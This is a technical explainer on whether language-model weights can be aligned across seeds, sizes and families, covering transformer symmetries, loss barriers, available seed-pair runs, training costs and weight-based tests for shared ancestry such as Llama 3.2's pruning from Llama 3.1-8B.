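# Aligning the weights of language models across sizes and families: whether it can work and what would count as evidence

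## What it means for two language models' weights to correspond

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights are the millions to hundreds of billions of numbers that training adjusts to make those predictions good. Two models can predict almost equally well and still have weights that look nothing alike, because each training run arrives at its own internal coordinates. Weight alignment means looking for a transformation that makes one model's weights correspond to another's. It has partly worked for small models of identical shape that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. It is still unknown whether it can work for large models of different sizes, or for models from different developers.

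### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on compressing them, describes their design. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of $D$ numbers. This vector, called the residual stream, runs through the whole network, and each block computes something from it and adds the result to it. The blocks alternate between attention and feed-forward blocks.

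A feed-forward block multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\phi(xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

Each number in the middle is a neuron. One column of $W_1$ holds its incoming weights, and one row of $W_2$ holds its outgoing weights. Many recent models add a third matrix, whose output multiplies the neurons' values, acting as a gate.

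An attention block moves information between positions in the text. It has several heads that run in parallel, and it sums their outputs. Each head has four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ together determine how strongly one position draws on another. The value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ determine what the head adds to the residual stream as a result.

Normalization layers between the blocks keep the numbers in range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, described in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), does not subtract the mean. This difference determines which transformations are available for alignment. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

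For *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained small models in the style of OpenAI's GPT-2. These models have six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and each layer has eight heads and 2,048 neurons.

Two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds have the same shape, so every matrix in one has a counterpart of equal size in the other. The runs differ only in their starting values and, often, the order of the training text. Models of different sizes within a family (models from one developer that share a design, tokenizer and training recipe) differ in shape, because a larger model generally has a wider residual stream, more layers and more heads. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) includes Alibaba's Qwen3 family in its table of commonly merged models, with sizes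 from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Across families the tokenizer changes too, so row 5,000 will usually represent different pieces of text in the two embedding matrices. The blocks may also differ in kind. Mixtral, from Mistral AI, sends each token to two of eight expert networks, where the original Llama has a single feed-forward block.

### Two neurons that swap places

Subtracting one model's weights from another's fails as a way to compare them, even in the easiest case, where the two models have the same shape and differ only in their random seed. A network with two neurons is enough to show why.

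Let the network take a single number $x$, and let $\phi$ be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The incoming weights of the two neurons are $1$ and $-1$, and so are the outgoing weights. The network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. For an input of 3, the neurons' values are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. Swapping the neurons, each with its incoming and outgoing weight, changes the incoming weights to $-1$ and $1$, and the outgoing weights likewise. For an input of 3, the neurons' values are now 0 and 3, and the output is still 3. Every weight has changed sign, but the network computes the same function. Averaging the two networks weight by weight makes all four weights zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

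These weights are the worst case, but averaging any two-neuron network with its swapped copy produces two identical neurons, each halfway between the originals. The averaged network can therefore compute only what one neuron, counted twice, can compute.

A layer with $h$ neurons can be ordered in $h!$ ways. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) multiplies these counts over the layers to get the number of equivalent versions of a network. For the small GPT-2-style models above, the feed-forward neurons alone give $(2048!)^6$ versions, a number with more than 35,000 digits. There is no reason to expect two runs with different seeds to end up at the same version.

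### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

Reordering neurons is a function-preserving transformation, meaning that it changes the weights but not the model's output for any input. Transformers have several such transformations. Each one alters one weight matrix to change the coordinates of an internal vector, then alters the next matrix to undo the change. This works if the operation between the two matrices commutes with the change, so the nonlinear operation at each point in the network determines which changes are possible there.

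In a feed-forward block, the activation function $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately, so there are few ways to change the weights without changing the block's output. For GELU, the smooth activation function used in GPT-2, Theus and colleagues allow only reordering the neurons, which replaces $W_1$ with $W_1P$, $b_1$ with $b_1P$ and $W_2$ with $P^\top W_2$ for a permutation matrix $P$. With ReLU, one can also split a neuron into two partial copies, which helps somewhat when one model has more neurons than the other. Reordering attention heads also leaves the attention block's output unchanged, because the block adds up the heads' outputs.

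The residual stream has much more freedom, since only normalization stands in the way. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ (one with $Q^\top Q=I$) rotates or reflects vectors and keeps their lengths. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that one can apply any such $Q$ to the stream of a transformer with RMSNorm and leave the output unchanged, given the following replacements:

$$W_{\text{embed}}\to W_{\text{embed}}Q,\quad W_{\text{in}}\to Q^\top W_{\text{in}},\quad W_{\text{out}}\to W_{\text{out}}Q,\quad W_{\text{unembed}}\to Q^\top W_{\text{unembed}}$$

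Here $W_{\text{in}}$ stands for every matrix through which a block reads from the stream, and $W_{\text{out}}$ for every matrix through which it adds to the stream. Output biases are multiplied by $Q$ along with $W_{\text{out}}$. The proof follows a vector through the network. The embedding now produces $xQ$ instead of $x$. RMSNorm divides by the vector's length, which $Q$ preserves, so its output is the old output times $Q$. The $Q^\top$ in the next input matrix cancels this $Q$, and the nonlinear part of the block receives the same input as before. The output matrix then applies $Q$ again, so the block's contribution is in the same coordinates as the stream it is added to. Because every block adds to the same stream, the whole network must use a single $Q$.

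RMSNorm also multiplies every coordinate by its own learned factor, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different factors. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates models in order to store their weights in four bits, therefore first folds these factors into the neighbouring matrices. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction, the vector of all ones (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026), and an arbitrary rotation moves that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues write the subtraction as a matrix, $M=I-\tfrac1D\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and multiply it into the embedding and into the output matrices that come before the normalization. They fold the learned scale into the matrices that come after it. The normalization is then a plain RMSNorm, and the model's output is unchanged. Anyone comparing two models has to do this to both, or part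 of the measured difference will be an artefact of where each model's scale factors are stored.

An attention head has no nonlinearity between query and key. The attention score depends only on the product $W_QW_K^\top$, so for any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_QA$ and $W_K$ by $W_KA^{-\top}$ leaves the score unchanged. Similarly, $W_V$ can become $W_VB$ if $W_O$ becomes $B^{-1}W_O$. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product $W_VW_O$ is identifiable from the head's output. Comparing a single query or value matrix between models is therefore not meaningful. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) counts an independent pair of such maps for every head, in addition to the freedom to reorder the heads. In the small GPT-2-style models, where each head has dimension 64, these maps and the rotation of the residual stream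 give roughly half a million independent directions in which the weights can move without changing any output.

Newer designs, such as Llama-style models, remove some of this freedom by using rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position in the text. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) work out which changes to the weights are still allowed. The score now depends on $W_QR(\tau)W_K^\top$, where $R(\tau)$ is the rotation for two positions at distance $\tau$, and an allowed change must preserve this product for every distance. If the rotation speeds are all different, that leaves one angle and one scale factor for each pair of coordinates. A head of 128 numbers then has 128 free parameters, compared with 16,384 without RoPE. This makes the search smaller,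 but comparing $W_QW_K^\top$ is no longer enough, because two heads can match exactly in that product and still attend differently to distant tokens.

According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), the value-output maps do not depend on how the model encodes position. Where several query heads share one key and value head, as in grouped-query attention, the whole group shares one map. In the gated feed-forward blocks of Llama-style models, one can scale up a neuron's ungated input and scale down its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the block's output. This would not work if the input passed through GELU.

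Yao and colleagues turn this into a principle: if a function-preserving transformation changes a quantity, that quantity is not a property of the model's function. Their example is a method that saves memory by discarding keys that point in similar directions. Two versions of one model with identical outputs can have different angles between their keys, so the method may discard different tokens in each. They grant the objection that training produced one particular set of weights, and that its geometry is a fact about the model one actually has. But they reply that such a fact belongs to the weights together with the run that produced them, and that anyone making a more general claim has to show that it holds across seeds and training runs. That seems right, since a comparison between two models is by definition a claim about more than one run.

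### Loss barrier and linear mode connectivity

The averaging in the two-neuron example suggests a test. Write $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for all the weights of two models of the same shape, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the average prediction error on some dataset. Walk in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and record how far the loss rises above what the endpoints would lead one to expect. In the definition of Theus and colleagues, the loss barrier is

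$$\mathcal{B}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)-\big(\lambda\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

Two models with comparable losses have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is close to zero. In the example, let the loss be the squared difference between the output and $x$. Both endpoints have a loss of zero and the midpoint has a loss of $x^2$, so the barrier is 9 for an input of 3. Swapping the neurons back reduces it to zero. The barrier therefore depends on the coordinates in which the two models are written, and alignment becomes the optimization problem of finding the pair with the lowest barrier among all function-preserving versions of the two models. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) argue in *Git Re-Basin* that reordering neurons is often enough to bring separately trained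 networks into nearly the same basin of low loss, though they also give a counterexample.

Definitions of the barrier vary, and they give different results when one model is better than the other. Crisostomi subtracts the plain mean of the two endpoint losses, while Song and Zheng subtract the larger of the two. Suppose the endpoints have losses of 3.0 and 4.0, and the loss along the path is 3.9 at the midpoint and never exceeds 4.0. The weighted average gives a barrier of 0.4, the plain mean gives 0.5, and the larger endpoint gives 0, which would count as perfect connectivity. Crisostomi avoids this problem by requiring the endpoints to have nearly equal losses. A small and a large model will rarely meet that requirement, so a barrier claimed between them means little unless the formula is known. If the models have different shapes, a map must bring one into the other's shape before a straight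 line can connect them.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that two models are "the same inside" may mean quite different things.

The weakest claim is that the models behave alike, giving similar answers or assigning similar probabilities to the next token. This claim concerns only their outputs, which can agree on a test set even when the networks have entirely different designs.

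A stronger claim is that one can map the two models' activations onto each other. To test this, one runs both models on the same texts, collects the residual-stream vectors, and fits a linear or affine map (a stitching map) from one set to the other. If the map fits well on new text, the two models hold similar information at those points. But a map can also fit the sampled inputs only because there are too few of them. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues that once the vectors have at least as many entries as there are sampled inputs, a similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps generally cannot tell any two models apart. This would happen with 4,096 entries and 1,000 samples, for example. Even a map that fits new text doesn't show how each model computed its activations, since one may use a single head for a computation that the other spreads over three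 heads and a few hundred neurons.

Weight correspondence means that, after a suitable transformation, a neuron in one model has nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights as its counterpart in the other, and an attention head has nearly the same products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$ as its counterpart. Neurons and heads can be compared individually, but the residual stream has no natural units, since any rotation of it is as good as any other, so its correspondence has to be between subspaces. Models of different width also need a correspondence between subspaces because their units cannot pair off one to one, and Theus and colleagues use rectangular maps for that case. A close enough match in all the weights would make the activations and behaviour match too, but matching activations or behaviour does not imply that the weights match.

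Finally, two models may share a history, because one descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. This matters in practice because, as Song and Zheng explain, models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint (that is, trained further from the same saved weights) keep the order of hidden units that the original training established, so their weights correspond without any transformation. Shared ancestry can therefore produce an excellent alignment score even if separate training runs don't find the same solution.

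The open question is how closely weights correspond between models with no shared ancestry, especially models of different sizes and families. Separately trained models never compute exactly the same function, so no function-preserving transformation will turn one into the other, and correspondence is a matter of degree. One can measure it by finding the transformation that brings the two models' weights closest together, then comparing the remaining difference with what the best transformation leaves between unrelated weights.

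### What a working alignment would give

One use of alignment is in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Researchers search laboriously for a circuit (a group of heads and neurons that together do some job) or a feature (a direction in the residual stream associated with some concept), and they establish the result only for the model they searched. With a reliable alignment, they could search a small model and then locate the same circuit or feature in a large one. They would still want to check the result by intervening on the large model, but checking one candidate takes far less work than a new search.

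The other use is merging. A merged model takes no more compute to run than one of its constituents, whereas an ensemble has to run them all. Crisostomi reports that merges made up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard of Hugging Face, the main public repository of models. He finds that the open-source community most often merges models that share a pretrained base. For example, developers can merge a model that writes code with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that codes in Japanese, provided both were trained from the same checkpoint. Alignment would remove that condition and let developers combine models that different organisations had trained from scratch.

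## Choosing model pairs: different seeds, shared ancestry and the missing large-scale reruns

The first pair to align should be two runs of one training recipe that differ only in their seed. Every harder pair of separately trained models contains this difference too, because models of different sizes or from different developers also started from different random weights. If a method cannot align two seeds of one model, its failure across sizes is not evidence that size is the obstacle. If it can, the seed pair's score is a natural ceiling for harder pairs. For example, if two seeds of a small model score 0.6 on an alignment scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.5 between that model and a larger one would be a good result, even though it is well below 1.

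This ceiling is a guide, not a mathematical bound. Two large models trained from different seeds may align better than two small ones, so a comparison across sizes needs such a pair at each size.

### The runs that exist

The most useful public collection grew out of the Pythia suite. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens of English text. They did one run per size on each of two versions of the text. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for a total of ten per size with the originals. All the weights are public, including 154 checkpoints (saved intermediate states) for each run.

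In these runs the seed changes both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. The training code shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so two runs read the same collection cut and joined in different places. This matters for the ceiling because the original Pythia models of different sizes all read the same data in the same order. The original 160M and 410M models therefore share a data order that two seeds of the 410M model lack. A fairer comparison across sizes would pair the original 160M model with one of the newer 410M runs.

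Van der Wal and colleagues standardized each model's accuracy on four tasks and found only two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, which were more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. These were also the only runs whose loss spiked during training. A pair that includes either seed might align badly just because that run is unusual. The ten seeds at 410M make 45 pairs, 28 of which include neither outlier.

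Van der Wal and colleagues also list the earlier collections. The MultiBERTs are 25 runs of BERT-base, an older model that fills in masked words rather than predicting the next token, and only five of the runs come with intermediate checkpoints. Another group released ten GPT-2 runs at two sizes, 124 and 355 million parameters. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models in the style of Meta's Llama-2-7B on 210 billion tokens each. This collection would matter most for large models, but Van der Wal and colleagues report that its checkpoints are not publicly available.

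Two studies from 2026 cover model sizes between 410 million and 7 billion parameters, though neither set out to study seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, makes later training on text more efficient. It uses three seeds for each of two 3-billion-parameter configurations and a single run for every other configuration, including those at 7 billion. The paper links to a Hugging Face page, but the page may not hold all the repeats, so anyone planning to use these models would need to check.

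The warmed-up model in this collection starts from the same random weights as its plain counterpart, so the two are not independent, even though the warmed-up model trained on brackets for 500 steps before training on text. A valid seed pair has to come from two different initializations.

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens each. They kept five different shares of each of two corpora and trained three models, each with a different seed, on every selection. Such a grid would be valuable for studying weight alignment because it could separate the effect of a new seed from the effect of new data.

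There is also one seed pair at 7 billion parameters. For *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed two unrelated models that were as similar as possible, so they trained the open OLMo design twice on the same dataset, with different initial weights and a different data order. They stopped at 18 billion tokens, under three tokens per parameter. The unreleased Llama-style runs had 30 tokens per parameter, and the 410M Pythia models had more than 700. If the OLMo pair fails to align, we couldn't tell whether large models differ between seeds or these two needed more training.

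### How closely two seeds agree in their predictions

Models trained with the same recipe but different seeds reach similar accuracy but often give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, $\kappa$ between seeds was about 0.5.

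Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token distributions of five seeds at each PolyPythias size. Their measure of convergence is the negative of the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between two seeds:

$$\mathrm{conv}(s_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[-\sum_{s}p_\theta(s\mid s_{<t})\log\frac{p_\theta(s\mid s_{<t})}{p_{\theta'}(s\mid s_{<t})}\Big]$$

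Here $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the sum runs over every possible next token. The value is zero when the two seeds' predictions are identical and falls as the predictions diverge. They averaged this value over 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

Agreement between models trained from different seeds rises, falls and then slowly rises again during training. Until about step 16, all the models predict a nearly uniform distribution. Between steps 16 and 256 they converge sharply, because they are all learning how frequent each word is, regardless of context. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverge sharply as they begin to use context, each in its own way. After that they slowly converge again. The loss falls throughout, so the models get closer to the true distribution of text even while they diverge.

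In the last phase, larger models reconverge faster, while the smallest end training about as far apart as they began. Models trained from different seeds end up close on frequent words and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but further apart on rare words than they were at initialization. Fehlauer and colleagues found the same late divergence and reconvergence in the MultiBERTs, whose public checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases.

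These results concern outputs, not weights, but if the trend with size continues, seed pairs above 410 million parameters should be better candidates for alignment than the pairs now available. This extrapolates from five small sizes, and the 410M sample includes seed 3, one of the two outliers. The phases also suggest avoiding checkpoints as early as step 256, where two models agree closely because both have learned a table of word frequencies. Aligning them would reveal little about what language models learn later.

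### What a rerun costs

A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, $C\approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For 7 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens this gives

$$6\times(7\times10^{9})\times(2.1\times10^{11})\approx 8.8\times10^{21}$$

operations. An H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia, would need about 6,100 hours for this if it sustained $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second. Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $2.50 an hour the run would cost about $15,000. The table applies the same assumptions to the other runs and to three larger hypothetical ones.

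| Model | Seeds | Tokens per run | H100-hours per run | Cost per run at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, van der Wal and colleagues | 10 | 300 billion | 510 | $1,300 |
| 1.34B, Kim and colleagues | 3 | 70 billion | 390 | $1,000 |
| 3B, Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3 | 21 billion (their default) | 260 | $700 |
| 7B OLMo, Zhu and colleagues | 2 | 18 billion | 530 | $1,300 |
| 7B Llama-style, unreleased | 10 | 210 billion | 6,100 | $15,000 |
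| 7B, hypothetical | – | 2 trillion | 58,000 | $150,000 |
| 70B, hypothetical | – | 2 trillion | 580,000 | $1.5 million |
| 70B, hypothetical | – | 20 trillion | 5.8 million | $15 million |

Apart from the unreleased set, every run in the upper part of the table takes only a few hundred H100-hours. Researchers have trained larger models by cutting the number of tokens, so the larger seed pairs are also less thoroughly trained.

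Real training runs take more GPU-hours than the formula suggests. Biderman and colleagues report 33,500 GPU-hours for their 6.9-billion-parameter model on the A100, the H100's predecessor, or about $1.0\times10^{14}$ operations a second per GPU. That is a quarter of the speed assumed here for the H100. They also trained each model size on two versions of the data, then retrained the whole suite after revising some training settings. This brought the total to 544,280 A100-hours, four times the 136,070 needed to train one model of each size.

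In 2023 they decided against multiple seeds because 25 of them would cost about $10 million, which they called "ruinously expensive". If that figure covers one model of each size, it works out to 3.4 million A100-hours at roughly $3 an hour. On the assumptions in the table, the same work would now take about 770,000 H100-hours and cost about $2 million. An alignment study doesn't need 25 seeds, because three runs already give three pairs. Three 7-billion-parameter runs on 210 billion tokens would cost under $50,000, which a well-funded academic group could pay.

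Reruns become too expensive somewhere between that scale and the full training run of a large commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and repeating that once at 70 billion parameters would cost about $1.5 million. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that pretraining now often uses tens of trillions of tokens. At 20 trillion, training a 70-billion-parameter model with one extra seed would cost about $15 million, and few organisations other than the developers could justify spending that on a control.

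### Detecting shared ancestry from the order of neurons

Without reruns, researchers have to choose among published models, many of which descend from one another. Documentation may omit this ancestry or get it wrong, so it helps to be able to test for it from the weights.

Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if their random initial weights were independent, whatever else the models share. Two models trained on identical data can therefore be independent, and so can a model and another that learned to imitate its outputs, as long as each started from its own random weights.

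Their first test uses the permutation symmetry of neurons. Before training, the neurons in a feed-forward block are interchangeable, because the initialization treats them all alike. Common training algorithms such as Adam preserve this. If $A$ stands for the training run, $\theta^0$ for the initial weights and $\pi$ for a reordering of the neurons, then

$$\pi(A(\theta^0))=A(\pi(\theta^0))$$

Reordering the neurons after training therefore gives the same model as reordering them before. So training is exactly as likely to produce a shuffled version of a model as the model itself. Statisticians call such versions exchangeable copies, and shuffling produces any number of them without further training.

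To test two models, one computes some measure $\phi$ of their similarity, for instance the negative distance between their weights. One then shuffles the first model $T$ times, computes the similarity $\phi_t$ of each copy to the second model, and counts how many copies do at least as well as the original. Leaving aside ties, which the procedure breaks at random, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{t:\phi_t\ge\phi\}}{T+1}$$

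If the models are independent, the original is no more likely to match the other model than its shuffled copies are, so its rank among them is uniformly random and the p-value is exact. If one model descends from the other, only the original order matches. This result holds whatever data the models trained on and requires no assumption about how the second model was made. It would fail if the training method treated neurons differently according to their position, for example by giving each its own learning rate.

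With 99 copies the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit by matching neurons directly. They compute the cosine similarity between every neuron's incoming weights in one model and every neuron's in the other, then find the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the highest total. For related models, neuron 1 should match neuron 1, neuron 2 should match neuron 2, and so on. The rank correlation between the matching and this original order is

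$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi[i]-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

for a block with $h$ neurons. Its distribution for independent models is known, so one can turn $r$ into a p-value without making any copies. The p-values from different blocks are independent of one another, and Fisher's method combines them into one.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. According to public records, 69 pairs share ancestry and 141 do not. All 69 related pairs had p-values below $2.2\times10^{-308}$, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. These included pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had trained Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens. The p-values for the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected, so the false-positive rate equals the chosen threshold. A threshold of one in a million would give practically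 no false positives or false negatives on this set.

Outputs were a much less reliable sign of shared ancestry. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed more from those of Llama 2 than the predictions of two unrelated models did.

The independent pairs are useful in themselves because they are public and exist at scales where public seed pairs are scarce. The first Llama and Llama 2 have the same shape at 7 billion parameters, and the tests gave no sign of common ancestry (p-values of 0.60 and 0.25). The same is true of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 at 70 billion. Because these pairs differ in training data as well as in seed, a successful alignment would be impressive, but a failure could be due to either difference.

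### A test that survives reordering

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its neurons, and the first test will then fail. It also requires both models to have the same number of neurons. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test on the gated feed-forward block found in Llama-style models:

$$f(x)=D\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot(Ux)\big)$$

Each neuron has a row in the gate matrix $G$ and a row in the "up" matrix $U$, and the block multiplies the two resulting numbers. Reordering the rows of one matrix therefore requires reordering the other in the same way. The test runs text through both models, matches the neurons once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, and measures how well the two matchings agree. Both matchings recover the same shuffle in a shuffled descendant, but they should be unrelated if the models are.

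This test has no proof behind it, but it worked on the same pairs. Every related pair scored at or below $2.2\times10^{-308}$, and the scores of the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. To try to defeat the test, Zhu and colleagues replaced each of the 32 feed-forward blocks in Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, in turn with a randomly initialized block of twice the width, and trained the replacement to imitate the original. The test still detected the relationship every time, although the score rose to about $10^{-26}$ in the worst case, where the replacement had imitated poorly.

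The first test detects only a shared order of neurons, so it would classify two seeds as independent even if they had learned exactly the same neurons in a different order. The second test would detect such a pair, because both matchings would find the true counterparts. Its scores on the 141 independent pairs were evenly spread, which is some evidence that separately trained 7-billion-parameter models don't contain the same neurons.

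By a rough calculation, the test can detect even a small fraction of matching neurons. In a block of about 10,000 neurons, the correlation between two unrelated matchings varies by chance by only about 0.01. If both matchings found the true counterparts of 3% of the neurons, the correlation would be about 0.03, which would be unmistakable over 32 blocks. However, matching by cosine similarity would miss about half of all true counterparts. Their up activations would have opposite signs, because flipping the signs of a neuron's up weights and outgoing weights leaves the block's output unchanged. The test also compares each block only with the block at the same depth, and it cannot detect a correspondence between subspaces that doesn't appear in any single pair of neurons.

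Of these pairs, only the two OLMo models differ in nothing but the seed. Zhu and colleagues used them to check for false alarms and got scores of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. They reasonably read these as noise, since four numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 will include one as low as 0.03 more than a tenth of the time. But the scores would also fall steadily if the two models were slowly developing the same neurons. Continuing both runs to a few hundred billion tokens would show which explanation is right.

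### How Meta cut down Llama 3.1, and why that is useful

The second test accepts blocks of different widths, so it can compare every block of one model with every block of another. Zhu and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1-8B and its smaller successors, Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B. They cite Meta's statement that it made both smaller models by pruning the 8B model, which means removing parts of it and training what remained.

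The 8B model has 32 blocks, and the 3B model has 28. Each of the 28 matched exactly one block of the 8B parent, in the same order, with a score below $10^{-4}$. The parent's unmatched blocks were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta seems to have removed every sixth block from the eleventh onwards. Within the first block, the 3B model's 8,192 neurons were scattered across the parent's 14,336.

For the 1B model, 13 of 16 blocks matched. The first six correspond to the parent's first six, the next five to the parent's blocks 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, and the last two to its blocks 31 and 32. Blocks 12 to 14 of the 1B model had no match below the threshold. The spacing suggests that they came from the parent's blocks 24, 27 and 30, but the scores don't confirm it.

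The Llama models at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters are a poor set for testing alignment across sizes. The two smaller models inherited their weights from the largest through pruning, so a good alignment among them would be a result about pruning. The Pythia models don't have this problem, because Biderman and colleagues trained each size from scratch.

The same inheritance makes a pruned model and its parent a good positive control, meaning a pair that a sound alignment method must be able to match. The two models do correspond, but their shapes differ and further training has blurred the match. Zhu and colleagues tested five pruned descendants, which differ from their parents in various ways.

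| Descendant | Parent | What pruning reduced | Blocks matched to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | Llama 3.1-8B | depth | 16 of 16 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | Llama-2-7B | width | 32 of 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama-2-7B | depth and width | 23 of 24 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | depth and width | 28 of 28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B | depth and width | 13 of 16 |

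The first two are the natural place to start. Minitron kept the first 15 blocks and the last one, so a method that handles differences in depth should match Minitron's final block to block 32 of the original model. Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B kept all 32 blocks and lost only width. A method that fails on either can't support claims about separately trained models. Success on both is only a minimum, since a method may find inherited neurons but miss a looser correspondence between models that share no weights.

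### How ancestry can pass for universality

Some researchers hope that different models converge on the same internal structure. A natural test is to search the weights of many public models for what they have in common, but shared ancestry among the models can badly distort the result.

The 21 Llama-type models are a good example. They come from just six separate training runs, and the rest are descendants. Suppose that an alignment score is 0.95 for every related pair and 0.05 for every unrelated pair. The average over all 210 pairs is then

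$$\frac{69\times0.95+141\times0.05}{210}\approx0.35$$

which one could easily report as moderate similarity across 21 models, although no two independent models have anything in common. A search for directions shared by all the weights would have the same problem, because the largest family would contribute most of the directions. Adding more fine-tuned models would make the pattern look stronger without adding a single independent observation. The relevant sample size is the number of separate initializations, and a study that claims universality should report its scores for pairs from different initializations on their own.

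Models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. StripedHyena-Nous-7B uses a different architecture from Mistral-7B, but Zhu and colleagues found that the two share parts. In the first block, the query matrices matched with a p-value of about $10^{-190}$, while the gate and up matrices showed no sign of a relation, with p-values of 0.52 and 0.72. A test of only that block's feed-forward neurons would have missed the connection. Anyone selecting models for a comparison across families therefore has to test the embedding and attention matrices as well, and to compare blocks at different depths in case a developer has removed or rearranged some.

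## Aligning two models of the same shape trained from different seeds

Aligning two models that differ only in their seed means finding one rotation of the residual stream for the whole network and an order for the neurons and heads in each layer. Researchers have done this by comparing the models' activations, comparing their weights, or training the transformation until the average of the two models' weights works well.

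### Activation matching

Activation matching pairs units that respond alike to the same text. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, worked out a version for transformers and tried it on five of the MultiBERTs. They run the same sentences through both models and record every neuron's value at every token. They then compute the correlation $C_{ij}$ between neuron $i$ of model A and neuron $j$ of model B, and look for the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the highest total:

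$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_{i=1}^{h}C_{i,\pi(i)}$$

This is the linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. Reordering model B's neurons by $\pi^*$ completes the step for that block.

The procedure matches attention heads in two steps. For every pair of heads, one from each model, it first finds the best matching of the coordinates inside them and records the total correlation. In a layer with 12 heads, this gives a 12-by-12 table, and the procedure then solves a second assignment problem on the table to pair the heads. It keeps each head's coordinates together because letting them move freely between heads, though simpler, would change what the model computes.

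The procedure needs some text but no training. Verma and Elbayad mostly used about 100,000 sentences from books and found that using more or fewer had no consistent effect on the barrier. They suspect the kind of text matters more.

The assignment's main weakness is that it pairs every unit, even one that has no counterpart. In the MultiBERTs, the average correlation between paired units was much higher after alignment, but no more than 0.3.

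### Weight matching

Weight matching looks for the transformation that brings the two models' weights closest together, without using any text. Theus and colleagues extended it from reorderings of neurons to rotations.

The rotation comes from a matrix $R$ that collects every weight vector written in the coordinates of the residual stream: the token embeddings, and the vectors through which neurons and heads read from the stream and write to it. Each vector is one row. If the rows of $R_A$ and $R_B$ correspond, the best rotation solves the Procrustes problem

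$$\min_{O^\top O=I}\;\|R_A-R_BO\|_F^2$$

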